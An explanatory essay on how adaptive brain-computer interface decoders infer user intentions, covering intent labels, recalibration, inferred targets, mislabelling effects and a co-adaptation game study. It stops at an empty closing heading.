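# Whose intentions does an adaptive neural decoder serve?

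## Neural decoders, intentions and the sense of agency

A neural decoder is an algorithm that turns signals from the brain or muscles into a command for a device, a word on a screen or a setting for an implanted stimulator. Most decoders are part of a brain–computer interface, a system that measures brain activity and converts it almost immediately into something useful to the person. The researcher Vidal coined the term in 1973, according to the review *Brain-computer interface*. People with paralysis now use these interfaces to steer cursors and robotic arms, to type and to speak. Some people with Parkinson's disease have implanted stimulators that adjust to the activity of the surrounding tissue.

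A neural decoder infers what its user wants from a noisy recording and its designers' assumptions about the user's likely aims. Many decoders also keep changing after the first day, and some retrain on data for which nobody has confirmed the right answers. A device can therefore perform well by its own measure without doing what the user intended.

### From electrodes to feedback

*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) describes how devices that restore movement work. Electrodes measure activity in a region of the brain. Software reduces the recording to features, such as counts of the electrical spikes that neurons fire, or the power of slower field potentials, which reflect a larger patch of tissue. The decoder maps those features to a movement command, which the device carries out. The user sees the result and changes what they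 do next.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant used by a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which had also severely impaired his speech. Surgeons had placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network converts features of the recorded brain activity into probabilities for English speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model then finds the most likely sequence of words. The words appear on a screen, where he can correct and rate them. Of 183,060 sentences in his personal use, 53.3 per cent came out entirely right, he corrected a further 12.9 per cent, and he rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. The researchers could score the decoder themselves in tests where he copied sentences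 from a screen, because they knew the right answer. In his own conversations, his rating was the only check, because only he knew what he had tried to say.

The user also has a mapping, from an aim to a pattern of neural or muscle activity. Engineers call this the encoder, and it changes with practice. Dadarlat and colleagues review experiments in which researchers rotated the relation between neurons and cursor movement, and the subjects' brains compensated within tens to hundreds of trials. Changes that required new patterns of correlated activity took days to learn. This learning is one reason the decoder that best predicts movements from old recordings may help little in live use.

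When the user and the decoder both adapt, the process is called co-adaptation. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, treat the two as players in a game, each with an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize. Designers normally intend the machine to help the user, but the user may care about effort or personal preference as well as success at the task. If the designers do not know how the user weighs these, they may be unable to match the machine's objective to the user's.

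### Why decoders need updating

A decoder for electrodes inside the cortex becomes less accurate over time, even if the user stays steady. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, list several causes: the array shifts in the tissue, the hardware degrades, individual neurons change, and so does the user's behaviour. A neuron's baseline firing rate can change within minutes, while what it responds to tends to change over days.

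Researchers measured baseline shifts and drift in neurons' preferred directions across 73 cursor sessions with one participant over five years. A shifted baseline adds a constant push to the cursor. On an index where 1 means a push as strong as the user's greatest effort, the average within a session was 0.24 on data not used for training. After one to two weeks, the median reached about 0.79, which makes control almost impossible. Software can subtract a constant push fairly easily, but drift in preferred directions is harder to correct. The typical angle between the weights of decoders fitted to two data sets was 41 degrees when both came from the same session and 71 degrees when they were recorded one to two weeks apart.

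The standard remedy is to stop and recalibrate. The user steers towards a series of targets set by the researchers, and each target supplies an intent label, which is the system's assumption about what the user was trying to do. Training treats this label as the correct answer. The user can't use the device for anything else during recalibration. Wilson and colleagues instead inferred the targets from the cursor's path and retrained the decoder on those, which gave the participant a month of control without a supervised session. But an inferred target may not be the one the user intended, in which case the decoder is trained on an incorrect label.

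### Two kinds of closed loop

Engineers use "closed loop" for two arrangements that give the user very different roles. In one, closed-loop control, the user sees or feels the interface's output and can choose how to correct it. If the cursor veers left, the user can aim further right.

In closed-loop stimulation, also called adaptive stimulation, a device reads brain activity and adjusts its own electrical output without a command from the patient. The handbook chapter *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes its use in Parkinson's disease, so far the only condition for which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The device tracks beta power, the strength of rhythms between 13 and 35 cycles a second in a small structure deep in the brain. Beta power accompanies slowness and rigidity and falls when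 medication or stimulation works, so it serves as a biomarker, a measurable stand-in for the symptoms. Someone has to decide which signal to track and at what levels the device should respond. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, the clinicians who programmed the devices reported difficulty with both decisions.

"Open loop" is just as ambiguous. For a decoder, it means training data collected without giving the person feedback on the decoded output. For a stimulator, as in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026), it means continuous stimulation that does not respond to changes in brain activity.

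### Movement, goal and considered wish

A device can serve one of a person's intentions while frustrating another. *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) distinguishes three levels of intention, and *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) refines the account. A distal intention is a considered wish or plan. It can precede the act by years, and during the act it keeps the person's actions and their side effects in line with the person's reasons and values. A proximal intention ties the plan to the present scene, for example to picking up this cup now, and works at the speed of conscious perception. A motor intention sets the fine detail of the movement, very fast and mostly outside awareness. All three can control an action at once.

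Suppose someone has resolved to drink less coffee but now reaches for a full cup. A robotic arm that reproduces the attempted reach serves the motor intention. Software that recognises the cup and completes the grasp serves the proximal intention. Neither has any information about the resolution. An adaptive stimulator is even further from the person's intentions, because beta power is a sign of a symptom and corresponds to none of these three levels of intention.

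Electrode placement partly determines which level of intention a decoder can read. Activity in the primary motor cortex predicts the details of movement well, and Dadarlat and colleagues note that researchers often use it for moment-by-moment cursor control. The posterior parietal cortex plans goals, and researchers have mostly used it to decode choices among discrete options. The levels overlap, however. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it over, so a signal about the grip carries some information about the purpose.

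The levels of intention can also conflict within a fraction of a second. Pacherie discusses an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which people pointed at a green target. They were told to follow the target if it jumped but to stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When the target did both, people whose movements fell in a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds often pointed at the new position anyway. Their motor system had corrected the reach before the decision to stop could take effect, so a flawless decoder of motor signals would have reproduced that movement.

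The philosopher Brozzo objects that motor intentions are not really intentions, because people have little conscious access to them and cannot check them against their beliefs. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that higher levels of intention constrain the motor level from the start and normally catch discrepancies as the action unfolds. That seems a reasonable answer for an unaided body, but with a decoder it holds only if the interface gives the user time to notice a discrepancy and a way to stop the action.

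### Control, the feeling of control, and authorship

A user has actual control when the output depends causally on what the user does, in the way the user intends. For speech devices, Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, distinguish executory control, over whether the device speaks and what it is to express, from guidance control, over how the utterance takes shape as it is produced.

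The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action. It often tracks actual control, but loosely. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that the feeling weakened when the visible result departed from the decoded signal, except where the departure corrected a poorly controlled action. The virtual-reality paper *Mine Works Better* cites earlier work in which people felt agency over a device that they did not control at all. A user's report of feeling in charge is thus evidence about the experience and, on its own, rather weak evidence about the mechanism. (How the feeling arises is a separate dispute in psychology.)

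Authorship concerns whether the content of a sentence is the user's own and whether the user stands by it. In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) call this ownership and distinguish it from both accuracy and control. They also point out that people often begin to speak with what they call hazy intentions, knowing that they want to agree or object but not yet which words they will use. Accuracy is then hard to judge because there is no finished sentence to compare with the output. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who accepts a nearly right sentence with the thought "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" This user endorses the sentence, even though software may have chosen most of it.

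Researchers disagree about how much a person can hand over to software without losing anything important. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, ranks autonomy in three levels, from operational to strategic to moral, and argues that patients can delegate the lower levels to a device while keeping their moral autonomy intact. This argument fits a robotic arm, whose user rarely cares about the angle of the elbow, better than it fits speech. Maslen and Rainey hold that choosing the goal matters most for movement, but that control over the process matters more for speech, because people express themselves through the particular words they use.

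### Following the signal and predicting the wish

A decoder can follow the signal alone, or combine it with a prediction of what the user is likely to want. Bayes' rule describes the combination. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, treat the intention as a hidden variable, which the device can only infer. Before looking at the signal, the system holds each goal to be likely to some degree; this is the prior. The neural evidence is how well the signal fits each goal. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior:

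P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose there are two goals, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2, and the neural signal favours B by two to one. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for B, which rescale to probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The system picks A, although with equal priors it would have picked B. To overturn this prior, the signal would have to favour B by more than four to one.

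That may be the right approach over many choices. If the signal points to the true goal two times in three, whichever goal that is, the two policies compare as follows.

| Share of choices the system gets right | Following the signal | Predicting with the 0.8/0.2 prior |
|---|---|---|
| When the user wants A | 67% | 100% |
| When the user wants B | 67% | 0% |
| Overall, for a user who wants A 80% of the time | 67% | 80% |
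| Overall, for a user who wants A 50% of the time | 67% | 50% |

When the signal is noisy, prediction helps a good deal with ordinary wishes but fails completely with unusual ones, and average accuracy hides this failure. The predicting system in this example always picks A, whatever the user's brain activity. Fu and colleagues treat that constant choice as the chance level that a decoder has to beat. They add that an informative signal guarantees a better result only when the priors are equal. Here the priors are unequal, and although the signal is informative, no decoder can use it to do better than 80 per cent.

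A better recording removes the conflict. If the signal were right nine times in ten, it would favour the goal it indicates by nine to one, which would outweigh the prior, and both policies would make the same choices. Repeated readings can also overcome the prior. Three independent readings that each favour B by two to one together favour it by eight to one, so the system switches to B. The user who wants B therefore has to try three times, while the user who wants A succeeds at once, and repeated attempts are possible only if the device waits before it acts.

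The rule rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the prior of 0.8 describes this user's current intentions, but it may describe other people, a laboratory task or the same user last year. In speech devices, much of the prior comes from a language model. If the system then stores its own choice of A as the intent label for the next round of training, its errors will look like confirmation of the prior. The second assumption is that all mistakes are equally bad, which is what makes the most likely goal the best choice. If A opens an email and B calls a nurse, missing B is far worse. Once missing B is more than twice as bad as missing A, the system should pick B, even with the same posterior of 0.33.

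The first question about any decoder is what it optimises, since a decoder can have a high average score and still never carry out a rare request. The second is who chose that objective: the engineer who counted all errors alike, the clinician who set a threshold, or the user. The third is what stands in for the user's intention. It may be a target on a screen, a sentence to copy, an inferred destination or a rhythm in the tissue, and each can differ from what the person wants. The fourth is how a mismatch would be detected. A test against the system's own labels will not reveal it if the labels are wrong, and the user's sense of agency may not reveal it either. The last is who can correct the mismatch, and how soon. The man with the speech implant can edit a sentence on the screen, but a patient whose stimulator responds to the wrong rhythm has no command to repeat.

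## Cursor decoders trained on an assumed aim

Which way someone wants to move a cursor is about the simplest intention a decoder has to infer, but no instrument measures it directly. With a healthy monkey, designers can use its arm movements as the intent labels for training. A paralysed person can't provide those movements, and even a monkey may steer a cursor with its brain activity differently from how it moves its arm. Designers therefore have to assume what the user intends, usually to move the cursor straight to the target.

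### The ReFIT Kalman filter

Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, built a decoder on this assumption and called it the recalibrated feedback intention-trained Kalman filter, or ReFIT. A Kalman filter updates an estimate, here of the intended cursor velocity, by weighing each new measurement against a prediction from the previous estimate. Two rhesus monkeys with 96-electrode arrays in the motor cortex received a sip of liquid when they steered a cursor to a target and held it there for half a second.

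1. The monkey moves the cursor with its arm. A regression links the arm's velocity to the recorded spike counts and yields a first decoder.
2. The monkey steers with that decoder. The computer stores the neural activity, the decoded velocities and the positions of cursor and target.
3. Software edits the stored velocities. While the cursor is off the target, each velocity keeps its speed but turns to point at the target. While the cursor is on the target, the velocity becomes zero, because the monkey has to hold still to get its reward.
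4. A second regression links the edited velocities to the neural activity from step 2 and yields the final decoder.

A paralysed person cannot perform step 1, so the team also tried a version in which the monkeys watched a moving cursor with both arms restrained. The resulting decoders did about as well.

The edited velocities are the intent labels. If g is the position of the target, p the position of the cursor and v the decoded velocity at time t, the label v* is

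v*ₜ = ‖vₜ‖ × (g − pₜ) / ‖g − pₜ‖ off the target, and v*ₜ = 0 on it.

Leaving out constants and a correction for cursor position, the second regression looks for the matrix C that minimises

Σₜ ‖yₜ − C v*ₜ‖²

where y is the vector of spike counts. The filter then runs this relation backwards, from spikes to velocity. Many other systems fit the decoder D directly, by minimising Σₜ ‖v*ₜ − D yₜ‖². Either way, the label's direction comes entirely from the assumption about the target, and its speed comes from the old decoder. As *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* points out, the method never infers how fast the user wanted to go.

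ReFIT uses the target only in training. In live use the decoder has no information about where the targets are, so it does not pull the cursor towards them.

Measured by time to target, ReFIT performed 75 to 85 per cent as well as the monkey's own arm and at least twice as well as the standard velocity Kalman filter. In one representative run of sixteen movements, the arm took 15.3 seconds, ReFIT 16.9 and the standard filter 32.2. The standard filter's cursor first touched the target only a little later than ReFIT's, but it then overshot and had to come back, which accounted for most of the difference. Gilja and colleagues found that the zero labels, which relate directly to stopping, improved live control even when nothing else about the algorithm changed.

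These figures reflect two innovations, since ReFIT also subtracts the effect of the cursor's position on neural firing. *Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* (2014) tested parts of the training procedure separately and found that estimating the intention improved target acquisition on its own. Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues adapted the monkey system for two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis* (2015). Two of the participants in *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* also used ReFIT decoders.

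A decoder trained on the assumption that the user aims straight at the target can still be used to steer along a curved path. In one of the monkey experiments, the team placed a barrier between the cursor and the target, so that the monkey had to steer around it. With a ReFIT decoder trained only on direct reaches, the monkey succeeded on 75 per cent of trials, compared with 77 per cent using its arm. A decoder can thus learn from straight paths which brain activity corresponds to "left" and "up", and the user can then combine them into a curve. If the decoder had been retrained on the barrier trials, the labelling rule would have treated every detour as an attempt to move straight through the barrier.

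Researchers disagree about how elaborate the labels need to be. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design* reports that a model of how a user controls both speed and direction produces better decoders. *A comparison of intention estimation methods for decoder calibration* (2018) found that simple labels, such as the target's position minus the cursor's, perform about as well as elaborate ones. It also warns that calibration methods produce arbitrary differences in cursor gain and smoothing, which can distort comparisons between decoders. This may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a more detailed model of how people steer towards a target helps little if the software assumes the wrong target.

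*Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* points out that a close fit to the labels does not guarantee a usable cursor. Training uses two proxies, the labels for the user's intention and the fit to those labels for the cursor's usefulness.

### Inferring the target after the fact

The straight-line assumption was probably right for a monkey that had to reach the target to get a drink, but someone writing an email has no assigned target. Gilja and colleagues suggested also decoding clicks, so that software could treat the location of each click as the target and use it to label the movements that led up to the click.

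Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, applied this idea with four people, two paralysed by a brainstem stroke and two with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. They typed on an on-screen keyboard with a neurally controlled cursor. After each selection, the software assumed that the user had been aiming at the selected key all along, a method the team named retrospective target inference. Since people also pause, drift and hesitate, the software used only moments from the last five seconds before a selection when the cursor was getting closer to the selected key. It also excluded moments when the cursor was already very near the key or about to select it.

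Each session began with an ordinary calibration on assigned targets. The participant typed with that decoder, the software trained a new one on targets inferred from the typing, and the participant then switched to the new one. Over 19 sessions, the participant typed 12.0 correct characters a minute with the decoders trained on inferred targets and 11.4 with the ordinary ones. The mean difference within a session was 0.60, with a standard error of 0.58, so the two performed about equally well, and the user did not have to stop typing to calibrate the new one.

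The team then combined the method with two corrections for shifts in baseline firing, one applied during pauses and one while the cursor was moving. In five sessions of one to two hours or more, typing speed did not decline. In two sessions without the method or either correction, it fell significantly. The technicians knew which sessions were which, but the participants did not. One woman typed in six sessions over 42 days without repeating the assigned-target task after the first day. The series ended when the click decoder became unreliable. Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues later extended retrospective labels to clicks in *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces*.

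The inferred targets may explain little of this success over a few hours. One man could no longer type when all three methods were off. With only the two baseline corrections restored, he made 11.6 correct selections a minute. He then made 11.1 with a decoder retrained on inferred targets, and 13.5 with the original decoder, which was an hour old. The inferred targets ought to matter more over days, as neurons' preferred directions drift, but the 42-day series used all three methods together, so their effects can't be separated.

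The method also needs a decoder that still partly works, because a user who cannot reach any target produces no labels for retraining it. Jarosiewicz and colleagues simulated 80 neurons and scrambled the preferred directions of varying fractions of them. Retraining always restored control when up to half were scrambled, did so in 17 of 20 runs with three quarters scrambled, and usually failed with all of them scrambled.

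### Labels from the path as well as the click

Wilson and colleagues designed their 2025 successor to learn from movements that end without a click, such as hovering over a menu. It divides the screen into a 20-by-20 grid of possible targets. A hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states from noisy observations, finds the sequence of targets that best explains the cursor's path. The designers assumed that a target stays put from one 20-millisecond step to the next with probability 0.999, and that the cursor tends to move towards it, less precisely at close range. They also treated all positions on the screen as equally likely at the start. They chose not to use spelling statistics to favour likely keys, so that the method would work outside typing.

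For each moment the model gives a likely target ĝ and a probability for it. The new decoder minimises

Σₜ wₜ ‖(ĝₜ − pₜ) − D yₜ‖²

where the weight w is the square of the highest probability that the model gives to any target at that moment. Uncertain labels therefore count for less. This weighting helped on one participant's recordings and made things worse on another's personal use of a computer, so a high probability in the model is no guarantee that the label is right.

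In a simulation of 60 days of drift, a user whose decoder never changed needed 9.6 seconds per target. Regular retraining cut this to 1.5 seconds when the software either knew the targets or inferred them from the cursor's path, and to 1.8 seconds when it inferred them from selections alone. A single retraining after 60 days cut it only to about eight seconds, because by then the old decoder's output was too poor for the software to infer the targets.

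In the month-long test with a human participant, the researchers assigned targets but hid them from the retraining algorithm, which let them check the result. The method outperformed both a fixed decoder with baseline correction and a method that realigns new neural activity with old. The evidence for personal use is more limited. Wilson and colleagues trained decoders on recordings of a second man emailing, browsing and reading, then tested the decoders on separate recordings with known targets. With more data, these decoders came closer to the performance of one trained on known targets but did not match it.

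By contrast, the cursor decoder in the home implant that Card and colleagues described in 2026 changes only during a calibration task, which the user can open from the menu at any time. Calibration takes the user a few minutes, but the labels come from targets that the system displayed, and the cursor's behavior does not change in the middle of an email.

### Decoder training as imitation

In *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015) gave these methods a common theory. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. Here the learner is the decoder, which receives the neural activity and the cursor's current state and outputs a movement. The expert is an "intention oracle", a formula that is also given the target and returns the movement the user supposedly wants. ReFIT's velocity rotation is one such oracle.

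Training repeats a loop in which the user steers with the current decoder, the oracle labels every moment, and a new decoder is fitted to all the examples collected so far. Because the current decoder determines where the cursor goes, the examples come from situations that arise in use, including the awkward ones that a poor decoder creates. The scheme also works for devices where "turn the velocity towards the target" has no clear meaning. An arm can touch an object with many combinations of joint angles, so for a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles, Merel and colleagues used a control program as the oracle to compute the best next movement.

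The theory comes with a guarantee about regret, the extra error that a learner accumulates compared with the best fixed decoder of the same type. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the decoders used on successive reaches, π° is that best fixed decoder, and o is the oracle's movement, then after K reaches

Regret = Σₖ Σₜ ( ‖πₖ − oₖₜ‖² − ‖π° − oₖₜ‖² )

with each decoder's output taken at the same moment t of reach k. For linear decoders, refitting on all the data keeps regret within a multiple of log K. The average per reach therefore shrinks towards zero: log K / K is 0.23 after 10 reaches and 0.05 after 100. Taking one small corrective step after each reach gives a weaker bound, proportional to √K. Averaging recent decoders gives a bound proportional to K, so the average need not shrink at all. The theorem concludes that at least one decoder produced along the way will have an expected error no larger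 than the best decoder's, plus the average regret, plus a term for any help the software gave during training.

This guarantee is about how fast a decoder comes to agree with the oracle. It assumes that the neurons' tuning stays fixed and that the user is not learning too. Models of co-adaptation drop this assumption. When tuning does drift, the moving average may be the better choice despite its poor bound, because it discounts old data. Most importantly, the formula measures every error against o and has no term for what the user wanted.

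In the basic simulations this made no difference, because the oracle also generated the simulated neural activity, so the user's intention always matched the oracle's. Merel and colleagues then considered users whose intentions differ from the oracle's. If the two always differ by the same rotation, the decoder learns the rotation and the cursor moves as well as before. If the user's intention varies randomly around the oracle's, performance declines gradually. They did not simulate an oracle whose errors depend systematically on the situation, and they doubted that such errors would often arise from one step to the next. That is plausible when an experimenter has assigned the target. In free use, though, a wrongly inferred target can mislabel a whole movement in the same direction, which is much less like random noise.

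### What wrong labels do

Suppose a user only wants to go right, written (1, 0), or up, written (0, 1), each half the time, and the recording is perfect, so the neural signal equals the intended direction. The system labels every rightward aim correctly but wrongly labels 30 per cent of upward aims as rightward.

Least squares sends each signal to the average of its labels:

D(1, 0) = (1, 0)

D(0, 1) = 0.7 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.7)

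When the user aims straight up, the cursor now veers about 23 degrees to the right and moves at 76 per cent of the intended speed. More data of the same kind will not correct these errors, because the averages will not change.

Measured against these labels, the faulty decoder has a mean squared error of 0.21, while a decoder that did exactly what the user wanted would have an error of 0.30, because its output would differ from the label on every mislabelled attempt. The regret formula compares the learner with the decoder that best fits the labels, which is the faulty one, so a learner with vanishing regret converges on the 23-degree error.

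Labelling mistakes bend the cursor's path when they are mostly to one side. If the system had labelled 15 per cent of the upward aims as left and 15 per cent as right, the sideways parts would have cancelled. The decoder would have sent "up" to (0, 0.7), moving the cursor straight up but slowly.

### Correcting the cursor and correcting the decoder

A user will easily notice a cursor that veers by 23 degrees, and can compensate. If the user aims about 17 degrees to the left of up, this decoder moves the cursor straight up at two thirds of full speed. Dadarlat and colleagues describe this quick kind of learning as re-aiming, in which the brain pairs activity patterns it already has with different targets.

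This corrects the movement, but the decoder doesn't change until it is next retrained. The result of that retraining depends on where the new labels come from and what the user was doing in the meantime. The table continues the example, with rightward aims still labelled correctly.

| Labels for upward attempts in the next round | User's signal when wanting up | Where the new decoder sends a straight upward aim |
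|---|---|---|
| Correct target | Straight up, (0, 1) | (0, 1): the error is gone |
| Correct target | Re-aimed left, (−0.29, 0.96) | (0.30, 1.04): 16 degrees off |
| The same 30 per cent wrong | Straight up, (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7): still 23 degrees off |
| The old decoder's own output | Straight up, (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7): still 23 degrees off, with a training error of zero |

The second row may be surprising because all its labels are right. The user has been aiming left to go up, so the new decoder learns that this signal means "up". The cursor then goes straight at full speed, and the user has no visible reason to stop aiming left. This is the fixed rotation that Merel and colleagues found harmless to performance. It is harmless as long as the user keeps up the habit, but time to target does not measure this habit.

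In the last two rows, the error survives because the labels never reflect the user's view. How often this happens in practice depends on whether users can still reach what they want. Wilson and colleagues argue that a user who sees the cursor going astray steers it back, so its path and end point reveal the true target even when the decoder is poor. Their simulations support this: retraining on inferred targets removed most of the error from decoders that started at least 70 degrees out of line with the neurons' tuning, while the rival realignment method could not undo its earlier mistakes. However, the simulated user always had a target, never changed it halfway and never settled for a different one.

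Real users do all of these things. Someone may head for one key, then change their mind and choose another. The rule used by Jarosiewicz and colleagues, which keeps only movement towards the selected key, catches some of these cases, but if the two keys lie in roughly the same direction, it also keeps much of the movement towards the first. The rule handles accidental selections less well. If the user tries to move the cursor up, but a faulty decoder moves it right and it selects a key there, the rule keeps that movement because it checks only the cursor's path, which the faulty decoder controlled.

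Typists usually notice a wrong letter and delete it. Jarosiewicz and colleagues treated each deletion as a sign of an unintended selection when they scored typing speed, but their three rules for choosing training data ignore deletions. A letter counted as a mistake in the score could therefore still be treated as the user's aim in retraining. Dropping deleted selections from the training data would be an easy fix. The team also suggested looking for error signals in the brain, which might reveal a mistake before the user responds to it. Neither method would catch an error that the user lets pass, such as a menu item that is close enough or a word that a language model corrected before it became a label.

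## The Washington experiment: a user and a decoder that adapt to each other

A decoder trained on correct labels can still leave its user worse off, because its training objective usually includes more than matching the labels. For example, many designers also penalize large decoder weights. This penalty is unrelated to what the user wants, but a user who learns to work with the decoder has to adapt to the penalty's effects too.

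A team led by Amy Orsborn and Samuel Burden at the University of Washington deliberately varied such a penalty. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published that year. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), details the methods and results.

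Fourteen people without movement disorders steered a cursor with the muscles of one forearm, as a stand-in for a brain interface. Both kinds of interface turn many noisy channels into a few movements while the user watches the result. Electrodes on the skin need no surgery, so the team could test more people than most implant studies can. But people have used their forearm muscles all their lives, and Madduri notes that users may learn at different speeds with different kinds of signal. The learning rates that suited this interface may not suit an implant.

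### The task and the two objectives

Each participant wore a grid of 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm and chased a target that moved unpredictably around a screen. The decoder was a matrix of 128 weights that turned the 64 muscle signals into a horizontal and a vertical velocity. Every five-minute trial began with random weights, so participants had little control at first. Some used the wrist like a joystick, while others opened and closed a fist, pointed a finger or waved the hand.

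About every 18 seconds, software looked for the decoder D that minimised this cost over the most recent data:

c_D = ‖D u − (τ − y)/Δt‖² + λ_D ‖D‖²

Here u is the muscle activity, τ the target's position, y the cursor's position and Δt the time between screen updates. The first term, the task error, compares the decoded velocity with the velocity that would put the cursor on the target by the next update, so the intent label again comes from the target. The second term is the sum of the squares of the decoder's weights, multiplied by a penalty λ_D that the designers choose. Madduri calls this sum the decoder's "effort", but it measures how strongly the decoder amplifies the muscle signals.

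The team assumed that the user minimises a similar cost:

c_E = task error + λ_E ‖E‖²

E is the user's encoder, the weights that link what the user sees on the screen to muscle activity. Larger weights mean a stronger muscular response to the same target, so they represent physical effort. This cost function is a hypothesis about how users behave. Nobody knows a given user's λ_E, or whether users minimise anything of this form.

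### A game with one number each

A version with one muscle channel and one direction of movement shows how the two costs interact. Suppose the target is at 1, the user responds with strength E, and the decoder multiplies that by D, which puts the cursor at DE. The user minimises (DE − 1)² + λ_E E² and the decoder minimises (DE − 1)² + λ_D D². Neither can improve by changing alone when both slopes are zero:

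(1 − DE) D = λ_E E

(1 − DE) E = λ_D D

Multiplying the two equations gives the cursor's position, and dividing one by the other gives the split of the work:

DE = 1 − √(λ_E λ_D)

E / D = √(λ_D / λ_E)

Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. Madduri solves the case of equal penalties, and the same equations cover unequal ones. With the user's penalty fixed at λ_E = 0.04, the designer's choice of λ_D has these effects:

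| Decoder's penalty λ_D | Decoder D | User's effort E | Cursor position DE (target at 1) | User's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Raising the decoder's penalty from 0.04 to 0.16 makes the user work 38 per cent harder, and the cursor stops 8 per cent short of the target instead of 4. The user's total cost doubles, and nearly all of the increase is effort. In a real tracking task, where the cursor jitters and lags anyway, the change might barely show in the task score. A designer can thus shift work to the user with a parameter that the user never sees.

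The designer can't set both penalties to zero, because every pair with DE = 1 would then be equally good and nothing would hold the user and decoder at any one of them. If only the decoder's penalty is zero, D grows without limit as the user relaxes. The model doesn't include noise, but in practice a huge D would make the cursor jump with every twitch.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which D and E are both negative. The user does the opposite of what seems natural, the decoder reverses it, and the cursor arrives at the same place. Both solutions have the same cost, so there is no basis in the model for choosing between them.

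### How fast the decoder should learn

An equilibrium is of little use if the user and decoder never reach it. In the model, each repeatedly takes a step that reduces its own cost. Madduri shows that, when both penalties are 0.5, they reach equilibrium if each step size is between 0 and 1, and do so fastest when both step sizes are 0.5.

That is a special case, because at those penalties the two step sizes do not affect each other near the equilibrium. They do when both penalties are 0.04. If the user's step size is then 0.1, the decoder's can be as large as about 0.91, but if the user's is 0.5, the decoder's limit drops to about 0.54. Above the limit, the user and the decoder each keep overcorrecting for the other's last change. The right speed for the decoder therefore depends on how fast its user learns, which the designer does not know in advance.

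At each update, the software blended the old decoder with the newly fitted one. A slow decoder moved a quarter of the way to the new fit and a fast one moved three quarters. The team combined these two speeds with two penalties, 100 and 1,000, and two sets of starting weights. Each participant did all eight combinations once, took a break and did them again.

Tracking error fell during trials overall, but significantly less with the fast decoder (p = 0.0001). The participants' estimated encoders also changed less in the fast-decoder trials. Madduri suggests that the decoder may have changed too quickly for people to match. The thesis also offers a more mundane explanation, that a slow decoder is less sensitive to random fluctuations in 20 seconds of muscle activity. If people can't keep up, the decoder has to change less often or by less, but if the data are too noisy, a longer recording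 for each update might be enough.

### What the penalty did

With the higher penalty, the decoder's weights were smaller, as expected from the formula, and the participants' estimated effort was larger (p < 0.05). The improvement in tracking did not differ significantly between the two penalties (p = 0.33), so a comparison based on tracking alone would not have distinguished the decoders. These results match the pattern in the table above.

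The tracking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team used pilot tests to choose two penalties that would not affect task error. It shows that a designer can change the decoder within some range without a visible loss of performance, but not that penalties in general don't affect performance. The difference among the 14 people was not significant, but there could still be a small real one.

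The cursor also moved faster on average with the lower penalty, although neither cost function includes speed. People differed in how they used the extra amplification. Some relaxed and kept about the same cursor speed, some worked as hard as before and moved faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri sorted them into these groups by eye and interprets the differences as possible personal preferences between speed and effort. If that is right, a single λ_E cannot describe these users, and a decoder tuned to the average user would suit some of them badly.

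The team chose the objective, and it sees being able to influence users as an advantage. Burden told Gillam that a rehabilitation interface could elicit muscle activity that is hard to ask for in words. A patient who wants a stronger arm may welcome a decoder that makes them work harder. Someone with a disease that causes fatigue probably would not, but the same penalty would make both work harder. Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation funded the study, and Gillam's article mentions Meta's muscle-reading wristband among products already on the market.

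### Did the users really adapt?

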